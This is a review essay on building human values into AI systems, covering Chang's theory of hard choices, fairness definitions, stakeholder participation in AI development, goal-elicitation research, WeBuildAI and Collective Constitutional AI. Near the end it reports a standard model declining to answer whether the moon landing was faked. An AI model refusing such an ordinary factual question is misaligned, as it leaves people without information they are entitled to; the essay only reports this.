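Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and a professional evaluation of ten leading tools judged them by how well they did it. If developers had involved patients earlier, those who had skipped appointments because they couldn't get time off work could have explained why low spending doesn't mean good health. Developers could also have tested for the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool, AEquity, that used just 1,024 patients' records to identify which of the same three outcomes would produce the least bias. But such a test can only compare outcomes that someone has already thought of and collected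 data on.

### Options that no single score can rank

Chang's second objection would apply even if every measure were perfect. She calls two options "on a par" if people can compare them but neither is better and they are not equally good. Usually each is better in some respects, and overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value, as she puts it in *Human in the Loop!* (2024). She calls a choice between them a hard choice, whether or not it is important, and her examples range from desserts to careers.

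Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, describes a choice between two jobs. Accounting would bring you more security and music more pleasure, and you judge that neither job is better overall. The accounting firm then offers another $500 a year, which improves that job, but you may still not think it better than music. If the two original jobs had been exactly equal, any improvement to one should have made it the better job.

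The same reasoning shows that no single score can describe your judgements. Suppose a system gives a score *s* to each of the accounting job (A), the music job (B) and the better-paid accounting job (A+), with higher scores for better options and equal scores for equally good ones.

1. Neither A nor B is better, so *s*(A) = *s*(B).
2. A+ is better than A, so *s*(A+) > *s*(A).
3. Therefore *s*(A+) > *s*(B), and the system must rank A+ above B.

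You judged that A+ was not better than B, so you can't keep all three of your judgements. The proof doesn't depend on how the system calculates *s*, so more data or a better formula would not help.

Reward models have a similar problem. Suppose raters split evenly between accounting and music, and 99% of them prefer the accounting job with an extra $500 to the same job without it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the extra money must then add about 4.6 points of reward. The model therefore predicts that 99% would also choose the better-paid accounting job over music, though $500 would probably change few raters' minds.

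In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interviewer asked Chang how much harm a forced ranking does, suggesting that AI might go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared it to always doing what well-meaning parents want. None of their choices need be bad, but you would become their version of you instead of your own. That is a good reason for people to choose their own careers, but it applies less well to allocating kidneys, because whoever ranks the patients is deciding about other people's lives.

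People have also long accepted ordinary software that cannot recognise hard choices, as Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. The existing kidney ranking is an example, since it always produces an order. Its fixed rules treat similar patients alike, whereas two surgeons settling hard cases for themselves might not. Wang thinks the problem becomes more pressing with AI because people use it for a wider range of tasks and supervise it less closely.

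### Asking a person to commit

Chang proposes that a machine should settle the ordinary cases itself, but stop and wait for a person when it recognises that its options are on a par. She doesn't want to keep machines from making decisions. She thinks they already make many and will make more, and that a ban would fail.

The person's role is to commit to one option. In Chang's theory, people can create reasons as well as discover them. If you commit to a life with Harry, you give yourself a new reason to choose him, and he becomes the best partner for you. He stays on a par with Tom and Dick if you drift into the relationship without committing. A machine might predict what you would do, but on this view its prediction can't replace your commitment, because the reason doesn't exist until you commit.

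*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes how this might work in recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system alerts the hiring committee, whose members clarify which values matter most for the post. Their answer decides between the candidates and changes the algorithm. Chang's human in the loop would therefore have considerably more power than a surgeon whose veto of an offer leaves the ranking unchanged.

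Wang sketches a way for a machine to recognise hard choices, which also helps to picture the update. The system keeps several scores instead of one, each with slightly different weights. If the same option comes out ahead on every score, the system chooses it. If not, the choice is hard. Suppose patient A would gain 20 years of life from a kidney and has waited 2 years, while patient B would gain 11 and has waited 9. A+ is patient A with an expected gain of 20.5 years.

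| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained + years waited | 22 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Years gained + 1.5 × years waited | 23 | 23.5 | 24.5 |

A+ ranks above A on both scores, but each of them ranks above B on only one. That matches all three judgements in the proof, which rules out a single score but not a set of scores. A large enough improvement can still decide the comparison. If A's expected gain rose to 22 years, A would rank first on both scores.

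Now suppose a committee commits to B because long waits should count heavily. The system could record that simply by deleting the first score, which would put B first, along with later patients in B's position. But with only one score left, the system would never again classify a choice between two patients as hard, and one committee's commitment would decide thousands of cases. If the system recorded nothing, it would have to ask every time, and people who answer a stream of requests tend to stop reading them. The designer would have to decide how far each commitment should reach and when people can reopen it.

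Chang's team has begun to build it on a modest scale, in a one-year Oxford project that uses simplified "toy" models and is funded by a British government grant for AI safety. Besides the recruitment work, the team is prototyping an app that uses a language model to help people with personal decisions. The app would identify hard choices, go through the values at stake and ask the user for a commitment. A separate, early-stage project with American and British military leaders would develop personalised algorithms for commanders. Neither the Oxford account nor the Cherwell interview reports testing whether people decide better with such a system, or whether it can tell hard choices from easy ones. Chang told Cherwell that the fix would be expensive and would mean rewiring the models' architecture.

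Stopping to ask is also impractical for some decisions. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car, which might face many hard choices on one journey and would be dangerous if it handed each of them back to the driver. Deciding who gets a donated kidney is less urgent, but the kidney deteriorates while people deliberate. In both cases it makes more sense for people to commit to a policy beforehand.

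### Is it really parity?

Some philosophers think that what Chang calls parity is something more familiar. She considers three rival explanations in *Hard Choices* (2017), and *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) sets out her replies.

A minority of philosophers think hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better. Chang answers with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is how good each one tastes to you. You have tried both, so you aren't missing any information. Whipped cream would improve the pie, yet it might not settle the choice. This reply is convincing for desserts, but it is harder to apply to a surgeon deciding which patient should get a kidney. Nobody can try out both transplants, and the surgeon may be undecided only because she is unsure how long each patient would live. Wang argues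 that some choices would stay hard even with perfect forecasts, such as that of Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother.

**Incommensurability**, in Chang's sense, means that two things share no unit of measurement. She agrees that this is common but denies that it makes choices hard. There is no unit for the enjoyment of watching television or of falling in love, and few people would struggle to choose between them. (Wang uses the same word more broadly, for any two options that are neither better, worse nor equal.)

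The options in a hard choice may be incomparable. Chang replies that people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option, which she argues they couldn't do if no comparison were possible.

The rival view that hard choices involve vagueness is more difficult to dismiss. "Tall" has no exact boundary, and perhaps "the better candidate for this kidney" has none either. The philosopher John Broome has defended a view of this kind. *Human in the Loop!* responds that when a concept is vague you may sharpen it however you like, so tossing a coin is acceptable, as it is under uncertainty or incomparability. In a hard choice, Chang says, the way the options compare never makes it acceptable to toss a coin, although outside reasons such as lack of time might. But Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.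 Chang's reply therefore depends on an intuition that her critics don't share.

This disagreement affects what developers should do. If hard cases come from ignorance, a system should gather more information. If they come from vagueness, engineers can pick any reasonable set of weights without doing anything wrong. Someone has to commit only if Chang is right. The proof about scores doesn't settle which view is correct, because it shows that a single score misdescribes people's judgements but doesn't explain why people make them.

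A machine would also have to tell these cases apart, and Wang argues that it can't do so from behaviour alone. Someone who books Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it at random, or may have deliberated until they preferred it. When raters split evenly, they may all find the choice hard, or half may firmly prefer one option and half the other. Even odds in a system's own predictions can mean that the options are equal or that the system is unsure. A language model can call a choice hard and explain why, but in Wang's view it does so by predicting text, without weighing the options itself. Designers could ask people to label hard choices, but most people would struggle to distinguish "on a par" from "equal" or "not sure".

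Wang's set of scores doesn't avoid the difficulty, because somebody must first decide which weights are acceptable. Wang has also not tested the approach. Still, it suggests a useful change to early elicitation. People setting the weights for a kidney score could give a range they would accept instead of a single figure.

A simpler method also leaves trade-offs to people. Wang describes research by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for sharing livers across the United States. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, how much access varied between regions and how far organs had to travel. They could then discard any policy that another one matched or beat on every measure, and let policymakers choose among the rest. This method can't be used to identify hard choices. Wang notes that it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake as options,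 since each offers something the other doesn't. But it shows people the trade-offs before anybody fixes the weights, which is much of what Chang wants.

### Deciding what people should not delegate

Goodman draws a stronger conclusion from Chang's theory, that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. He argues that machine learning needs a numerical objective, and hard choices don't have one. People's preferences may not be settled until they choose, so the reward function that a system tries to infer from their behaviour (as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) may not exist yet.

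Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 40 of the women and 20 of the men are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool would recommend 40 women and 20 men. Every qualified person has the same chance, which meets one definition of fairness, but women as a group are twice as likely to be recommended, which violates another. To equalise the groups, the tool would have to turn down qualified women or recommend unqualified men. Goodman cites a survey that found more than 21 definitions of fairness in machine learning, and a proof that several common conditions generally conflict. He concludes that some definitions are on a par and that people must commit to one before a system can apply it. He writes that delegating that commitment to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

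"Impossible" is too strong because, as Kozlovski says, it would be easy to write an algorithm that tells people what to do in hard choices. He objects that people would lose the power to shape who they are. A conflict between two definitions of fairness also doesn't prove that they are on a par, because one may suit the purpose better. The health-care software was fair in the sense that the same score corresponded to the same cost for both races. But the programme was for sick people, so it mattered more that the same score should correspond to the same level of illness.

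Some people may also be glad to hand over a hard choice. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it is sometimes welcome when a machine's decision leaves no person fully responsible. A doctor who must choose which of two patients gets the only kidney might well agree, but the patients might not if it left them with nobody to hold to account.

Chang and Goodman mostly consider commitments made by a single person or body. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the idea to systems that affect many people who disagree and have unequal power. They start with safety, arguing that every AI system needs an agreed definition of it but that the criteria in use are vague. For a kidney tool, "safe" might mean that few patients die waiting or that few transplants fail, and a policy that improves one could worsen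 the other.

Dobbe and colleagues distinguish two reasons why developers might not know what standard to apply. Sometimes a standard exists but the system has not yet learned it, so more data may help. In other cases there is no standard or consensus, and mathematics alone cannot supply one, so the people involved have to deliberate. Dobbe and colleagues identify three kinds of decision that require this deliberation, which the kidney examples illustrate.

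- **What the system can represent.** Should it record how far a patient lives from the hospital?
- **What it optimises.** How many years of life gained would justify making someone else wait another year?
- **How it fits into use.** Who can question a ranking, and who has to respond?

These decisions come up throughout development and again during operation, since the stages overlap and repeat. Developers end a deliberation with a commitment, which for Dobbe and colleagues is a pledge to stakeholders about how the system will operate. This kind of commitment is easier to check than Chang's, and it is also more modest because it records the developers' promise and doesn't claim to make one option better.

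Dobbe and colleagues also leave room for people to reject the result. They describe dissent as feedback that the system's developers haven't heard before and that challenges the agreement behind the design. Miriam Holman's lawsuit over lung territories fits that description. They want developers to set up channels for such objections, so that a patient wouldn't need to sue to raise one.

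## At what stage are people outside the company consulted today?

Companies that build AI systems mostly wait until there is something to test before consulting outsiders, and by then management has usually chosen the objective. The most detailed evidence is in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), which compares official advice with what practitioners do.

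They began with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of which were companies. The organisations included the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. Twenty-six recommended involving stakeholders to shift some decision-making power towards the people affected, and 26 recommended it to understand the setting a system would work in. Fewer gave anticipating risks (22), public understanding and trust (16) or outside scrutiny (15) as reasons.

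Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 practitioners, asking mostly about one system each person had worked on so that the answers would describe real practice. Of these practitioners, 58% said they involved stakeholders to understand their needs and 48% to make the system easier to use, but only 11% did so to give the people it affected some control.

Only 4% of respondents had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. For affected people who don't use the system, the figures were 11% and 32%. Kallina and colleagues did not find that practitioners were significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. For the public, that result rests on only three of the 37 respondents who expected an effect and two of the other 93. A real difference could easily go undetected with so few cases, but 34 of the 37 still hadn't involved the public.

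Practitioners most often involved outsiders through prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), in which people try a system and developers see where they struggle. Prototypes can be tested early, so the ten follow-up interviews are better evidence about timing. Eight interviewees said most outside involvement came late, and one said it started when the team had "something that we can give away or show". None described setting a system's objective together with its users or the people it would affect. Nearly all said their own management or a customer's had imposed the objective, although three had used outsiders to check whether it was worth pursuing.

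The sample has limits. Of the survey respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe and 78% had worked on AI for three years or less. Most came through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. It had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions. About two thirds of the systems were for use inside an organisation, which may partly explain why the public was so rarely involved. Ten interviews are also too few to show that something never happens. If a quarter of all practitioners set objectives with outsiders, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. On the other hand, the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement and probably attracted people who favour it, so Kallina and colleagues suspect that practice elsewhere is even weaker.

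### Projects that set out to involve people

Most researchers who call their work participatory don't consult people earlier either. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers and interviewed 12 of their authors. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its inputs, its objective or the score at which it flags a case.

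Sixty-eight of the projects used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play to draw out people's preferences or values, and 57 of those did so only once. No project let participants decide against using AI, partly because the way the reviewers chose papers would probably have excluded a project that had abandoned AI.

In public-interest work, by contrast, 85 of the 131 projects in *Voices in the Loop* involved people in formulating the problem, compared with 24 in design, 16 in training and 9 in developing the model. The catalogue leaves out projects that only tested a system on users, which is much of what Kallina's practitioners were doing. It can't show how common early involvement is, but it shows that organisations can involve people early when they want to. Community groups led 39 of the projects.

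### How much say people get

Asking people early achieves little if nobody has to act on the answer. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. She had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programme for poor city neighbourhoods, and her ladder has eight rungs, starting from the bottom:

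1. **Manipulation:** officials put people on powerless committees to win their support.
2. **Therapy:** officials treat the participants' attitudes as the problem and try to cure them.
3. **Informing:** officials tell people about a plan but give them no way to respond.
4. **Consultation:** officials ask for opinions without promising to use them.
5. **Placation:** a few citizens get to advise, but officials keep the right to decide.
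6. **Partnership:** citizens can negotiate with officials and make trade-offs.
7. **Delegated power:** citizens hold most of the votes.
8. **Citizen control:** citizens run the programme.

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The exercise in which 431 people weighed priorities for the kidney score would count as consultation, because a committee kept the power to decide.

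Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, applied the ladder to recent research on participatory AI. Most of the work informed or consulted people without sharing control with them. The papers were often so vague that it was hard to tell how much power participants had.

A method can be hard to place on Arnstein's ladder even when it is clearly described. *Going public* (Groves and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of people at commercial AI labs, puts surveys under non-participation, while Arnstein treated them as consultation. It puts citizens' juries under citizen power, but a jury only gives advice if the company can ignore its verdict. Arnstein warned that real programmes might need 150 rungs. It is more useful to classify a method by what the company must do with the answer than by what the company calls it.

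Arnstein also noticed that people tailor their answers to what they think is available. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. She suspected they had asked for something small because they thought they might get it, and that they might have answered differently if they had known free health insurance was possible. Prototype tests may have a similar effect. People who see a finished screen will probably comment on it, even if they would have preferred a different tool.

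### Why companies ask late

Involving people early costs money before it produces anything. A participant in the workshops behind *Co-Producing AI* said monthly meetings were feasible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Late, brief sessions are much cheaper, and a researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours. Groves and colleagues found it was often unclear who in a lab was responsible for participation, and that employers didn't reward the work.

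Companies may also not want to hear what stakeholders think. Eight of Kallina's ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between what stakeholders might say and their organisation's commercial interests, and seven saw conflicts with what managers or colleagues already believed. One lab employee who spoke to Groves and colleagues remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. A company can avoid unwelcome answers by asking only about details.

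In many companies, senior management, a strategy department or a customer chooses the objective, rather than the people who talk to outsiders. The development team then has to meet it. Delgado's interviewees said that stakeholders could often discuss how an organisation would use AI but not whether it should.

Kallina and colleagues suggest using the law to change these incentives. The law could require companies to report, at the start of a project, how they had agreed its objective with the people it would affect. Kallina and colleagues' survey suggests such a rule would need to be specific. Practitioners in regulated industries were more likely than others to involve their legal team (59% vs. 29%) and outside risk assessors (17% vs. 2%), but not the public (3% vs. 5%).

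Late testing is still worth keeping because people form some wishes only once they have something to try. But it is often the only stage at which companies ask people outside what they want, which is a problem.

**General-purpose models** have no defined group of users to consult, whereas someone could list the patients, families and surgeons with a stake in a kidney ranking. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in systems open to the public. They interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and argue that people must be informed and able to refuse before they can have real influence. Many people contribute to AI just by being online, and often they are asked to consent only to a website's terms of service.

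*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) says that no community-based process can realistically overcome the barriers of money and scale in training the largest models, which can cost more than a billion dollars. It focuses instead on systems that others build on top of these models for a particular school, profession or workplace. For example, nurses could help decide what a hospital's assistant does and what data it learns from. But they would have no say over the aims of the underlying model, and the paper leaves open who should govern those.

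### Objections to participation

Some critics worry that participation helps companies more than participants. "Participation washing" means claiming to have included people without giving them any influence. The practice is older than AI. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) note in *Power to the People?* that colonial projects used the appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. A lab employee described a modern version to Groves and colleagues: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

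*Voices in the Loop* proposes making claims about participation checkable by having every record of a participatory project state the stage, the groups involved, the decisions they could influence and how their input reached those decisions. A company could still ignore what people said, but others could notice more easily.

Another objection is that participants don't represent everyone else. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) looked at 37 AI projects and found that researchers usually did the recruiting and tended to recruit a system's users or the people who labelled its data. Some projects left out harder-to-reach people, such as the patients affected by a tool for health workers. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, 70% of practitioners said their samples were not inclusive enough. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of Delgado's 80 projects,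 and some used stand-ins, such as teachers playing children or actors playing patients.

Recruiters can make the sample more representative by working with community groups, paying people and offering flexible times, although a group's leaders may not speak for all its members. Representation also matters more for some tasks than for others. If people are setting the weights in a kidney score, a skewed sample will skew the weights, but if they are looking for faults, one patient who notices that something is missing may be enough.

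People outside the company may also not understand the technology. One of Delgado's interviewees said people without AI expertise "do not know how to discuss these issues". But developers have gaps in their knowledge too. The Scandinavian tradition of participatory design, which grew out of work with trade unions in the 1970s, expects designers to learn about people's work and those people to learn what the technology can do.

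Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. This changed the planners' view of the problem, and the two sides agreed to set up new sources of credit instead. Technical training would not have helped the residents make their point.

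The Denver planners only consulted people, which Arnstein classed as tokenism, but their case shows that consultation can change a project's goal when the people in charge are willing to listen. Critics reply that participants shouldn't have to depend on that willingness. Delgado and colleagues want teams to specify in advance how much authority participants will have, though they don't think participants need to own every project. They also argue that participation isn't always better than none, since it can exploit people or replace something more meaningful. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want communities to have a right to help govern AI, but accept that legal accountability and the need for technical oversight may limit participation in areas such as medicine. A company could still let outsiders make a binding decision on something specific, such as which attributes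 a ranking may use.

People who gain influence during design can lose it at launch. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an undated OECD.AI post that draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, reports that even highly participatory projects often dissolved once a system was running, and control went back to whoever had built or commissioned it. People whose goals changed after that had no way to get the system changed.

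### The frontier companies

Much less is known about the companies that build the most capable models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's discussion paper *Going public* (2023), which has the same title as the study by Groves and colleagues, reports that major AI companies were increasingly calling for public participation. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that people who use or are affected by systems like ChatGPT could be allowed to influence those systems' rules.

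In interviews with Groves and colleagues, the method that lab employees mentioned most was consulting outsiders about a product's design or usability. These outsiders were generally experts, not members of the public. Groves and colleagues concluded that the labs probably made little use of participation, and that participants had no decision-making power. The researchers couldn't rule out projects they hadn't heard about, because labs had little incentive to publish such work and one interviewee thought the details might count as intellectual property.

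AI companies probably consult outsiders more now. According to the OECD.AI post, every major AI lab runs some form of consultation, but the post doesn't say whom the labs consult, at what stage or what has changed as a result. Mushkani and colleagues (2025) write that in company-led participation, the company largely keeps control of a model's behaviour and training data and decides how much influence outsiders have. Kallina's survey doesn't provide these details either, because it doesn't report results for frontier companies separately. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 therefore supports the claim that these companies ask the public for views, but not that the public helps choose what their models aim at.

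## What methods bring in people's goals before a system is built, and what have they changed?

Software designers developed procedures for asking people what they wanted from a system long before modern AI. Three of the best known are goal-oriented requirements engineering, value sensitive design and participatory design. AI companies rarely let outsiders help choose an objective, but a few projects have built people's stated goals into a working model.

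### Drawing a goal tree

Requirements engineering is the work of deciding what a piece of software must do. In the goal-oriented kind, which took shape in the early 1990s, engineers first record why people want the software at all. They start from interviews, documents and complaints about the current arrangement, and then work roughly like this:

1. They write down every goal that someone mentions.
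2. They ask why the person wants it, which leads up to broader goals, and how anyone could achieve it, which leads down to narrower ones.
3. They keep dividing the goals until one person or one piece of software can take responsibility for each.
4. They look for goals that conflict and for events that would get in the way.
5. They settle the conflicts with the people concerned.

The output is a list of requirements, each with someone responsible for it and a goal that explains why it is there. A small tree for the imagined kidney tool might look like this:

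```
Make good use of donated kidneys and share them fairly
├── Make each transplant last
│   ├── Estimate how long the kidney would last in each patient  [tool]
│   └── Move patients up if it would last longer in them         [tool] ◄─┐
├── Keep waits fair                                                       │ conflict
│   ├── Record when each patient started dialysis      [hospital staff]   │
│   └── Move patients up the longer they have waited             [tool] ◄─┘
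└── Waste few kidneys
    ├── Send each offer within minutes                           [tool]
    └── Answer each offer within an hour                      [surgeon]
```

The goals conflict when a kidney would last 20 years in a patient who joined the list last month and 10 years in one who has waited nine years. The engineers can put one goal first, weaken one, or apply each to different cases. The 2014 kidney rules took roughly the third approach by treating the youngest and oldest kidneys differently.

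Asking "why" also separates ends from means. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of students who want to learn more. Some want to only because it will raise their salary, and would be just as happy with another route to the same pay, while others want the knowledge itself. A designer who doesn't ask why might build the wrong thing for some of them.

A goal tree makes a conflict visible, but it doesn't determine who should win. It also contains only the goals that somebody mentioned.

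### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value sensitive design in the 1990s to deal with values such as privacy and autonomy, which people may not think to request. A team starts with a proposed technology and the setting it would enter, then moves back and forth between three kinds of investigation:

- **Conceptual.** The team lists the stakeholders, including people such as donors' families who would never use the system, and works out what each value means in this setting.
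- **Empirical.** The team interviews, surveys and observes these people. It might learn that rural patients think a ranking is unfair if it ignores how far they live from a hospital.
- **Technical.** The team examines which features support or undermine each value. Extra points for living near the donor hospital would keep kidneys fresher, for instance, but count against those same rural patients.

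The method produces a design and a record of the values behind it and the tensions between them. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-step version for algorithms. Other researchers had developed this version for Wikipedia's bots. It begins with understanding the stakeholders and ends with testing the algorithm's accuracy and effects and whether people accept it. Lee and colleagues point out that the designers still interpret what stakeholders meant and make the trade-offs themselves.

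### Participatory design

In participatory design, the people who will live with a technology help design it. The process starts with a problem, a group of people who know it firsthand, and some agreement about what they may decide. Designers and participants act out situations where someone might use the system, then build and revise rough prototypes together. They end up with a shared design, and often a different description of the problem.

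*Co-Producing AI* adapts this to AI in five phases, from "co-framing" to "co-maintenance". Co-framing comes before any design work and should produce an agreed definition of the problem, a first list of risks and a plan for who takes part later. Communities would have a right of veto throughout the process. The proposal is based on a literature review and four workshops with 20 people, nine of them researchers, so it is better evidence of what such people want than of whether the process would work.

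Lee and colleagues describe what happened in Boston without this kind of agreement. Policymakers and developers built software to set school start times, with the good aim of reducing racial disparities, but they did not consider other things that mattered to the people affected. Those people objected, and the city never adopted the software.

### How much people leave out

All these methods rely on people being able to say what they want. Bond and colleagues tested this ability in MBA students, using decisions that mattered to them. The students first wrote down every goal relevant to the decision. They then saw a master list of about 30 goals, ticked the ones that applied, and marked which of those they had already written down. The ticked goals left unmarked were ones the students recognised but had not thought of themselves.

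In the first study, 62 students considered how to choose a business school. They ticked 13.6 goals on average but had thought of only 6.0 of them themselves. Seventy-one percent had missed at least one of their own top five. In the second study, which had 70 usable responses, people ranked the goals a week after making their lists, so that they would be less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. Thirty-five percent had missed the goal they ranked first.

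The third study tested whether more time would help. Twenty-eight students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their goals, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 goals they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed goals 6.8 for importance and the ones they had thought of 7.4.

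People can tick a box without much thought, and a list might give them new wishes as well as remind them of old ones. Bond and colleagues partly addressed this by including a goal that nobody had mentioned or ticked, mentoring other employees. The students rated it only 2.9, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw. But the experiment can't show that the students already held every goal they recognised. Whether stated preferences are stable is a separate problem.

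Experienced people did no better. When twelve executives described their goals for Seagate's new software company in interviews of about an hour, each mentioned an average of 14 of the 39 specific goals the group came up with. When they were shown the combined list, they agreed it represented what the company wanted.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for better ways to help people identify their goals. Showing people four sample goals first did not help. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, those who saw samples missed an average of 10.8 goals, against 7.9 for those who got no help, perhaps because the samples fixed their attention. Asking people to try a second time worked much better than giving samples, provided the request came with a reason. In another experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 goals and then received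 one of six requests.

| Request for a second attempt | Goals added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 |
| The same kind of request, with a warning that people usually list less than half of their significant goals | 2.77 |
| Warning, and add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, and think about four named categories | 3.56 |
| Warning, and add at least six | 3.90 |
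| Warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 |

The students rated the added goals about as highly as the original ones (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9), so the targets didn't just pad the lists. Bond and colleagues advise asking each person alone first, challenging them to double their list, and only then combining and discussing everyone's lists, because hearing other people's ideas early can narrow one's own.

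For the kidney tool, that would mean collecting goals from patients, families and surgeons separately before anyone drew up the attributes. The 431 people who weighed the priorities for the real kidney score worked from a finished list instead. It is less certain whether longer lists lead to better decisions. The 2008 experiments did not test this, and students choosing internships are in a very different position from patients thinking about a national ranking.

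### Sharing out donated food

Lee and colleagues built an algorithm with the people it would affect. They went further than most by turning each person's views into a model that could be used to vote. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations that can use it. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to distribute donations more fairly and reduce its dispatchers' work.

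Twenty-three participants took part over a year: staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the recipient organisations. Fifteen completed every individual session. The procedure went like this:

1. The researchers took eight factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders, including travel time, the poverty rate where an organisation's clients live and how long it had gone without a donation.
2. Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients. From these the researchers estimated a set of weights β for that person, so that a recipient with factors *x* gets the score β·*x*, the sum of each factor times its weight.
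3. Participants who continued wrote their own scoring rules for the same factors.
4. They compared the two models on new cases and picked the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
5. For each donation, everyone's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

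The learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of people's answers to 50 new comparisons and the handwritten rules 78%, compared with 50% for random guessing. But one man chose his own rules, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices. A volunteer realised while writing her rules that she had been favouring large organisations in some cases and small ones in others, and decided that size shouldn't matter.

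The voting rule was the Borda count, in which an option in position *k* out of *m* gets *m* − *k* points from each vote. According to *WeBuildAI*, all but one of the participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Suppose staff and donors, who together have 57 votes out of 100, rank three food pantries A, B, C, while the other two groups rank them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 57 × 2 = 114 points, and B gets 57 × 1 + 43 × 2 = 143. B wins because nobody ranked it last, even though a majority of votes put A first.

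In a test on past donations, the algorithm sent more food to needier organisations than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking people, because an algorithm that the researchers had designed alone, with some weight on poverty, might have done as well. The choice of factors, the weights and the division of votes came from the participants. They did not choose the problem, since the charity already wanted a matching algorithm.

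The group was also small and self-selected, and all but one of the participants were white. It did not include the people who eat the food. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them, partly because they seldom know where the food comes from.

### A constitution from the public

Nobody can build a separate scoring model for each citizen that covers everything a chatbot might be asked, so in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked people for general principles instead. Anthropic ran the project with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, using a training method called Constitutional AI. The method resembles RLHF, except that for some of the training a language model compares the answers. It picks the answer that better fits a written principle, and its choices train the reward model. The list of principles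 is called the constitution.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used the online tool Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution couldn't bring about, leaving 275 statements.

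To choose among these, the researchers sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a score, called group-aware consensus:

GAC = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2).

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 98% of one group and 60% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.588 and be excluded, even if the first group were twice as large as the second and about 85% of all voters therefore agreed. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

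*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is largely right, although the scoring gives a large minority a near-veto. It gives much less power to a small minority whose members are spread across both groups, as disabled people might be.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. This is an unusually clean comparison, and it found the following:

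- The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and raters found them equally helpful.
- The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large drop for disability.
- Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, and the standard model declined to answer.
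- The public model's answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

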